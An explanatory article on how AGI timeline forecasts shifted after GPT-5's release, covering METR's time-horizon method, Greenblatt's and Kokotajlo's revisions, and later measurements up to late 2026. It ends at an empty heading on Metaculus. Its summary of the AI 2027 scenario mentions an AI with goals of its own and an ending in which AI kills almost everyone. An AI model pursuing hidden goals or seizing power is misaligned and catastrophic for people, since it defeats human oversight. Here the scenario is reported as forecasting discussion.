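# How AGI forecasts changed after GPT-5, August to September 2025

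## What forecasters expected GPT-5 to show

GPT-5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Over the following weeks, several forecasters who had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within a few years published later dates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. The fullest timelines give a probability for every date, but many give only a median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. Some forecasts are for AGI, while others are for an AI that can do all the work of AI research or one that can replace a company's programmers, so two forecasters can give dates several years apart without disagreeing.

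GPT-5 appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a single product, but it contains several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length before it answers, and a router that picks between them. The new system replaced the older models as the default for free and paying users. OpenAI promoted it as "a significant leap in intelligence" and reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Goldman's *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a press briefing that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD level expert in any topic" and called the model a "significant step" towards AGI. The *GPT-5* page in the database of Epoch AI, a research group, ranks the model first of 136 on the day of release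 and 71st of 242 by late 2026.

Altman had been more guarded in July. In a post quoted by Daily Sabah, he said he wanted to "set accurate expectations" for GPT-5. He said it was coming soon, but that OpenAI planned to wait many months before releasing a model capable of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI already had such a model in its laboratory, so GPT-5 could not show the limits of the company's research.

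Much of the expectation came from the name. GPT-2, from 2019, could write a coherent paragraph. GPT-3 could follow simple instructions, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass a bar exam and help a programmer. GPT-4's leap came from computing power and data, and OpenAI hoped that more of both would keep producing better models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release*. On release day the Associated Press wrote in *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025) that observers were treating the launch as a measure of whether AI "is advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau". Early testers disagreed about the size of the advance. Two told Reuters that the model impressed them at coding and science but was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. The Decoder's *Reports say GPT-5 could arrive in August with improvements in coding* had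 relayed another tester's view that it was a major leap. Fortune (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, who found no sign of the huge advance that people had long expected.

The name GPT-5 was a poor test of the pace of progress, though, because OpenAI could give it to any model. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeats a rumour that three earlier models (GPT-4.5, o1 and o3) were each considered for the name at some point. He also points out that each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had meant roughly ten times the effective computing power, and that the data centres for another such step would probably not be ready before the end of 2025. Forecasters who wanted a result they could check in advance used a measurement instead.

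### Measuring AI by the length of the task

That measurement, the time horizon, comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

METR's researchers began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A task in the middle of the range takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. A long task, at about eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals with around five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the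 successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. The AI then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve. For each AI, METR estimates the probability $p$ of success on a task of human length $t$ as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

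where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the quantity of interest. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so $h$ is the task length at which the AI has an even chance: the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. For o3, the model that OpenAI released in April 2025, the two figures were about an hour and a half and about 20 minutes. The curve through those two points still gives o3 roughly an 18% chance on an eight-hour task, so the horizon is not a cliff.

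The 50% horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and o3's horizon was above that trend. The trend for 2024 and 2025 models alone doubles about every four months, but Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in it because it rested on only seven frontier models. The choice of trend greatly affects timelines. The slower trend reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) around mid-2029, and the faster one perhaps in 2027. Errors in the starting horizon matter much less. In an example that starts from o1's horizon, Kwa and colleagues found that halving the horizon delays month-long tasks by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays them by 4.8 years.

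A "two-hour horizon" refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The two hours are also the time needed by someone new to the work. When METR tried the method on faults in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict.

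Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), added that horizons vary widely by type of work and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. He also warned against giving AI every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

METR's time horizon estimates are also imprecise. Kwa put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the leading 2025 models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that replacing METR's curve with other reasonable ones lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

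In the summer of 2025, nobody had yet identified a further problem with the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, and found that difficulty hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024, when METR's estimates rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 39 for o1, so the four-month trend may have been fast partly because tasks in that range barely get harder as they get longer.

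### Why a jump seemed possible

Companies train a model like GPT-5 in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, and up to GPT-4, companies improved models mainly by doing more of this. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task, an automatic check determines whether it succeeded, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. RL suits programming and mathematics because a computer can do the checking, for instance by running tests on the code. OpenAI used RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, its scores were well above what forecasters had expected, and Wildeford recalls the thought that such models might now improve very quickly through 2025.

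Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the case for a very fast year reasonably compelling and gave three reasons.

- RL was still cheap. Companies spent little computing power on it, so they had room to increase the amount quickly. This would pay off if they could train directly on useful work, or if skill at something like competition programming carried over to it.
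- OpenAI had perhaps not yet tried hard at RL on agentic software engineering, in which a model edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. It seemed to have concentrated on problems that a model answers in one go. A serious attempt at the multi-step kind might bring rapid gains.
- Larger pretraining runs might start to succeed. Earlier ones had gone wrong for what looked like somewhat random reasons, and better algorithms were available.

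In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt retrospectively defined "very fast" as a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. His AGI forecast depended a good deal on whether this would happen. At the start of 2025, he had given about a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research and engineering by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033.

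Others doubted that RL would scale so easily. Kwa and colleagues thought it might explain the faster growth since 2024, and on balance expected it to speed up the trend, but they acknowledged that companies might already have made the easiest gains. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that feedback takes longer to get as tasks get longer, because an AI doing a two-hour job has to do two hours' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it did it right. He was writing about AI that operates a computer, but the point also applies to long programming tasks. Patel also observed that o1 came two years after GPT-4, even though the training method for models like o1 looks simple in hindsight.

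One participant in the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, the kind companies can use for RL, but every seven months on more realistic ones. If so, a high score for GPT-5 on METR's tasks would have overstated how fast AI was becoming useful.

### Greenblatt's prediction

By July 2025 Greenblatt had already moved some way from the case for a jump. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4 in May, and on the hypothesis of easy gains from RL both should have been better at software work than they were. METR's figures were 54 minutes for the first and, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, 80 for the second, against 92 for o3. Greenblatt concluded that there was no easy way to get a massive improvement from RL on multi-step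 programming, or at least that Anthropic had not found one. (He thought it plausible that Anthropic was substantially worse at RL than OpenAI.)

OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since the demonstration. Greenblatt had also come to think that o3's training involved more software work than he had first assumed. If so, OpenAI had already used some of the room for improvement that had seemed untapped, and had gained only modestly from it. He hadn't seen pretraining produce a much better model either. Elon Musk's company xAI seemed to have scaled up training a great deal for Grok 4, but Epoch AI lists that model's horizon as 1 hour 50 minutes, not far above o3's. Greenblatt gave this less weight because xAI might have done the scaling badly.

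GPT-5 was a better test than any of these because it would arguably be OpenAI's first major release since o3, and the company was rumoured to have focused on practical software engineering. A few weeks before the release, Greenblatt posted a prediction based on o3's horizon, which he took as 1.5 hours (a later version of METR's paper has 110 minutes). On the faster trend, the horizon would double in the four months between the two releases, reaching 3 hours. He lowered this to a median of 2.75 hours because the trend was already steep, Opus 4 had disappointed, some early reports suggested GPT-5 would too, and he suspected that METR's tasks might give misleadingly low results at longer lengths.

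He also said beforehand that he would change his mind if the result was above 6 hours, two doublings from o3. That would mean software progress in 2025 had been fast, and he would naively expect it to continue. He thought this plausible but unlikely. A result below trend would also change his mind, because the case for rapid gains from RL on software work would then look weak. Wildeford's model gave a similar central figure of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so 6 hours would have surprised him too.

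The test was much better at detecting a jump than a slowdown. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, o3's 1.5-hour horizon would grow to about 2.2 hours in four months, and METR's error bars easily cover both 2.2 and 3 hours. Greenblatt noted that the difference between a two-hour and a three-hour horizon is hard to measure. He said he would want to look at several benchmarks, and suggested waiting two to six weeks after the release before making any larger change to his timeline.

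## GPT-5's measured time horizon and Greenblatt's revised forecast

METR published its time horizon estimates for GPT-5 when the model came out. According to tdko, who relayed them in a forum thread, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 to 4.5 hours), compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (8 to 65 minutes), compared with 20 for o3. In July, Greenblatt had predicted 2.75 hours, which was 28 minutes above the 50% estimate but within its confidence interval. The interval excludes the 6 hours that would have convinced him that software progress had become fast. A participant in the same thread added that some of GPT-5's failures were spurious, and that without them its horizon might have been 161 minutes, four minutes below Greenblatt's prediction.

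o3 came out on 16 April 2025, 113 days before GPT-5. The two 50% horizons imply a doubling time of

$$\frac{113}{\log_2(137/92)} \approx 197\ \text{days}$$

which is close to the long-run trend of seven months and well short of the four-month one. Two noisy scores are a thin basis for a growth rate, though, and METR itself took a more bullish view of the year. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation said that AI capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. Both readings can be right if most of the year's gain came with o3.

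### From 25 minutes to a month

Greenblatt thought this was a real possibility. In his 20 August post on Redwood Research's blog, he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But he noted that the 2025 figure could reflect a one-time bump from o3, and that growth since then could be nearer the historical average. He expected the next two years to feel much like the last two, with a doubling about every 170 days. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028.

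The forecast that mattered more to him used the 80% horizon and tasks that take a person a month, because he thought that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at around that level. The distance from GPT-5's 25 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is

$$\log_2\frac{167\times 60}{25} \approx 8.65\ \text{doublings}$$

and 8.65 doublings of 170 days take about 1,470 days, or four years. That gives August 2029. To get there by the start of 2028 instead, the horizon would have to double about every 100 days (Greenblatt says 96), roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend. He gave this a probability of about 25%.

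The date in this calculation depends much more on the assumed doubling time than on GPT-5's exact score. If both of GPT-5's horizons had been a fifth longer, as Greenblatt predicted in July, the date would be about six weeks earlier. With 2025's doubling time of 135 days instead of 170, it would be ten months earlier.

The probabilities in Greenblatt's post are for the full automation of AI research and development, though its title refers to AGI. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

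The nearer date moved more because month-long tasks are only the first stage in automating AI research. Greenblatt's median estimate was that automating research engineering would take around two more years, even with AI helping. Automating the rest of AI research, including choosing what to work on, might then take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these gaps to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. That is still somewhat early for a median because, as Greenblatt explained in a 2026 post, each stage has some chance of taking very long, so the median of the total is later than the sum of the medians.

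Full automation by the start of 2029 would require AI to complete month-long tasks well ahead of the trend, followed by two short gaps. An unusually fast 2025 would have made that much more plausible, but progress had not been that fast. Greenblatt concluded that most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 now involved a sizeable breakthrough. The 2033 forecast depends less on a jump in progress. He also saw a reason to raise the probability for 2033, because another year on or above the trend made it safer to extrapolate. He judged that the lack of a jump slightly outweighed this, so he lowered the probability by five points.

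A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have wanted only the cheapest model that could match its competitors. Greenblatt replied in the comments on Redwood Research's blog, "This update isn't mostly from GPT-5". The release had prompted him to write up what he had concluded from the year so far, and he conceded that a different title would have been more accurate. His own arithmetic supports his reply, because GPT-5's score moves the date only a little.

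### The disagreement with Kokotajlo

Greenblatt highlighted two disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AI to automate AI research sooner than Greenblatt did. Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which this happens within a few years.

They disagreed about whether growth would become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. There is a good argument that it eventually must. A person does a long task as a series of short ones, repeatedly working out what to do next. An AI that could do both, and could notice and fix its mistakes, would have no obvious limit on the length of the tasks it could do. Kwa accepts a version of this argument in his note for METR, reasoning that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth has to speed up eventually.

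Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether this would happen before AI could do month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that it would cut the time horizon's average doubling time from his trend of 170 days to 85, and thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%. The faster rate would bring month-long tasks forward by two years, to August 2027.

- A plain exponential still fitted the data well, after a good many doublings.
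- In people, full generality seems to arrive at tasks of a few months. Someone who can manage those has the skills for a project lasting years, but the skills for a week's work are not enough for several months'.
- He expected the same point to come later for AI than for people.

On the forum LessWrong, where the Redwood Research post also appeared, a commenter raised an opposing effect, the slow feedback on long tasks that Patel had described in June. An AI learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months to produce a single attempt. The commenter thought it an open question which effect was stronger. Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. Kwa reports that in the model later built by Kokotajlo's group, changing the one parameter that governs this effect can move the date at which AI replaces a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

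Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long it would take to go from AI that can do month-long tasks to AI that automates research engineering. Greenblatt thought it would probably take more than a year, while Kokotajlo expected a shorter delay. No measurement in 2025 could settle this, because nobody had a test with month-long tasks. Greenblatt doubted that METR's tasks could measure much beyond eight hours, and his month-long horizon refers to a hypothetical extension of them.

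### How far the trend can bear the weight

Several readers objected to relying on METR's data at all. One LessWrong commenter called it the best available for extrapolation but "only one data set", and said it might not imply what people thought. Others complained that such benchmarks cover only a small part of software engineering.

A more specific problem was the shortage of long tasks, as METR's original set had only 14 of eight hours or more. In November 2025, METR checked how much room was left to measure longer horizons. It scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model on each task. The agent's horizon was about 10 hours, which METR considered biased upwards because the method picks each model's luckiest results. The forecast month-long horizon was therefore far longer than the tasks could measure.

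METR also often estimated rather than measured how long the long tasks take people. The larger task set it released in January 2026 had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR 2026). A consistent error in the other 26 would distort the apparent growth rate, since recent models are the ones whose scores depend on long tasks. Kwa reports a colleague's worry that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

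*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results and accounted for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28–47%. Greenblatt's method relied mainly on the doubling time, so these results are somewhat reassuring for his forecast. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

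Greenblatt's starting point also has a weakness. Nguyen and Fithian identified the range between 2 and 30 minutes as one where doublings are easier. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was near the top of that range, so almost all of the 8.65 remaining doublings would be harder.

### Later measurements

METR's larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old set to 214 (3 hours 34 minutes) on the new one, and o3's rose from 94 to 121. This shortens the doubling time between the two models from 197 days to about 137. Greenblatt's July prediction implied that GPT-5's horizon would be 1.83 times o3's. The ratio was about 1.5 on the old tasks and is 1.77 on the new ones, so the apparent shortfall came largely from the choice of tasks. The new figures also no longer suggest that growth returned to a slower rate after o3.

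The table compares the later models' time horizons with forecasts that assume the horizon doubles every 170 days. Each forecast starts from GPT-5's horizon on the same set of tasks and runs to the later model's release date.

| Model | Released | Tasks | 170-day forecast | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | Old | 3 h 29 min | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
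| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Old | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | New | 5 h 34 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | New | 7 h 29 min | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Every interval contains the forecast, so no single result refutes it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, scored below the forecast, but METR called it an on-trend improvement, with a score between what the seven-month and four-month trends predicted. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, barely longer than GPT-5's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, looked well ahead of the forecast on the old tasks and almost exactly in line with it on the new tasks.

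Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest evidence of faster growth. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, nearly three times that of a model two and a half months older. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10–20% and, according to tdko, reduced Opus 4.6's to 12 hours. That still implies a doubling about every 104 days since GPT-5, if GPT-5's figure stays at 214 minutes. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, and one participant in the thread attributed the jump to noise, noting that METR's next result put GPT-5.3 below GPT-5.2.

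Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally either, but she still changed her mind. In January, her median forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By 5 March, that already felt much too conservative to her, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The trend across many models also suggests a doubling time shorter than 170 days. On the new tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days. METR says the difference probably arose because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. The exact rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included, but on both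 sets the doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than Greenblatt forecast.

### Greenblatt's revision in 2026

Greenblatt moved back towards earlier dates, mostly in February 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he wrote that his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to a bit below 30%; he specifies perhaps 26% in a footnote. This was roughly the probability he had given for that date at the start of 2025.

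METR's trend was part of the reason. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's coding model of the same period had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did too. He now put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months, shorter than the 135 days he had calculated in August.

Greenblatt also had new evidence from very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In his own trials on two software projects, each of which might take 3 to 30 person-years, an AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance for it. The AI can write tests for its own program and keep improving the program against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. He estimated that the 50% horizon on this kind of work, when it needs few new ideas, was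 about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the 4 times he had expected.

Greenblatt now thought growth on these easily checked tasks was already well into the superexponential range, and had got there somewhat earlier than his median forecast. This bears directly on his argument with Kokotajlo but doesn't settle the original bet, which was about METR-style tasks at 80% reliability. On a research task where progress depended on good ideas, the same setup achieved only between a few days and a little over a week of work. Greenblatt thought AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

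A reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a post by Kokotajlo's group, noticed that the measured trend could not explain all of Greenblatt's revision. If 80% time horizons doubled every 125 days, they would reach one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than in his August forecast, yet his median for full automation seemed to have moved two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Much of the revision therefore came from his expectations about progress beyond the measured data.

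He also wavered on his new median. In the same discussion, he first gave early 2031 for full automation, then said on reflection that this was not quite his view and that he had moved slightly later. His own post gives early 2031 as the median for a weaker milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

### The newest figures

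METR's tasks soon became too easy to test Greenblatt's forecast further. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that few tasks were left for the best models to fail. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the time horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's revised figure, it would not have reached 16 hours until August.

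Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a further update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. This lends some support to the gap Greenblatt expected between automating engineering and automating research as a whole.

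His expectation of steady progress has fared worse. Earlier in November, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic (discussed in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and METR judged that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought a substantial speed-up from automation might begin when AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which he expected in 2029 based on his trend.

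Cotra estimated how much research labour would have to increase for overall progress to double. Progress also comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guessed about ten times. In April, after Anthropic had published a figure of four for the productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true gain of that size would radically shorten his timeline. Cotra's estimate is well above that, but outsiders can't check much of the basis for it, because most of the evidence that METR's investigators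 found most informative is redacted from their public report.

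## How the AI 2027 authors and forecasting communities changed their dates

Kokotajlo pushed back his AGI forecast in August 2025, just after a conversation with Greenblatt. He and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, have published their estimates often enough that the dates and reasons for most changes are known.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), their best-known work, is a concrete scenario, published in April 2025, of how AI might develop from that year on. In the story, AI agents improve at programming until a leading company fully automates its coding in early 2027. AI then does more and more of the research that improves it, and within about a year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down after finding signs that its AI has goals of its own, and in the other it keeps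 racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

### Why the title year was early

When the AI 2027 team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. In November 2025, the team added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

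A forecast's mode, or most likely year, can be years earlier than its median because AI can arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 50% over the following decades. The mode is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

The team also published a forecasting model, mainly to explain their reasoning. To predict when a superhuman coder, an AI that can fully automate coding, would arrive, the model first extrapolated METR's time horizons and then estimated how long a horizon an AI would need to automate coding. Two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. He added a year to get his date for AGI.

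The model's results depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve, with 45% weight on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on something slower. Lifland told AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave it similar weight to exponential growth because he was unsure how much the data supported his view and many people disagreed. The blogger titotal criticized the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, and reported that Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and would change the write-up.

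### What GPT-5 can explain

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists the two men's median forecasts for AGI. The table also includes the changes they made later in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | no new figure | 2033 |
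| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no new figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | slightly earlier |

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, before GPT-5 was released, citing corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo had also begun to push his date back before GPT-5. His median had been 2027 since late 2022, and he changed it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of Lifland's work with Nikola Jurkovic on the gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and automating real work.

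Kokotajlo's August revision is the one that GPT-5 might explain. He recommended Greenblatt's post, said he agreed with its direction, and put his own median at around the end of 2029. But Greenblatt had attributed most of his own change to the year as a whole, so Kokotajlo's agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5 was decisive. Given the timing, GPT-5 could have had some influence, but Kokotajlo did not write at the time how much it had.

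In November Kokotajlo said that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave a date of around 2030. His assessment covered everything released since April, including GPT-5. Lifland moved his date to 2035 the same month, based on early results from a new model that the group published in December as the AI Futures Model. That model still relied on METR's time horizons, so GPT-5 could have affected it only as one data point among many.

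Several newspapers overstated these changes in January 2026. They compared the old mode of 2027 with new medians, and some mistook Lifland's dates, which the group's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both medians had moved much more in the past. Kokotajlo's went from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

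### Checking the scenario against 2025

*AI 2027* predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025, so readers could soon check some of its forecasts. Its clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report that they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, and GPT-5 scored only slightly higher, at 74.9%.

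Some readers thought this too harsh. One, writing in early October, preferred to count scores from runs in which a model makes several attempts in parallel and submits the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% that way at the end of September. The same reader compared the 65% that the scenario predicted for August on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, with Sonnet 4.5's 62%. Others pointed out that the 62% was for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. It's hard to say whether the correction made the target easier, because an older Claude model scored 28% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the original and 31% on the corrected version.

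If AI had almost reached the August targets by late September, progress was about 20–25% slower than in the scenario. The reader calculated that the scenario's January 2027 events would then happen around June 2027. A critic put the shortfall at 33% or more. Under either estimate, the scenario's first few months are a weak test of its most contentious part, which is how much AI speeds up its own development. The scenario includes little of that speedup before 2026, so results from 2025 can't show whether it will be as strong as the team expected.

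Lifland and Kokotajlo did their own grading in February 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they trusted this figure less. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind their prediction, mostly because they now thought it had been smaller in early 2025 than they had assumed. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

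### Did GPT-5 refute the superexponential curve?

The sharpest dispute in August 2025 was over a graph that the team had shared alongside the scenario. It showed the 80% time horizon growing along a curve on which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, then infinitely many doublings take

$$T\,(1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{0.15} \approx 6.7\,T$$

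With a first doubling of four months, the horizon would become infinite in a little over two years. The team had picked the 15% so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right point in the story.

On the day of GPT-5's release, one forum user thought the curve looked badly wrong. It projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes. To reach four hours by then, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year.

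One of the scenario's authors replied that progress did seem slower than in *AI 2027* and apologised for the graph. He said the curve was a simplified version of the model, but thought it reasonable for people to judge the team on it. He then took the full model's simulations, kept only those with superexponential growth that reached the superhuman coder milestone in 2027, and compared GPT-5 with the central one. He found that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that simulation, either before or after he fixed a mistake in how the model handled AI's contribution to research.

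Both sides had a good case because they were testing different curves. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading puts the 80% horizon at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which they by then said contained an error. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best 80% horizon did not reach three hours until April 2026, so the published curve failed. The match with the central path is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a superexponential curve looks much like an ordinary exponential in its early stages. Selecting simulations that reach the milestone in 2027 also shows only that such a date was still possible, not that it was likely.

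### Metaculus and other forecasters

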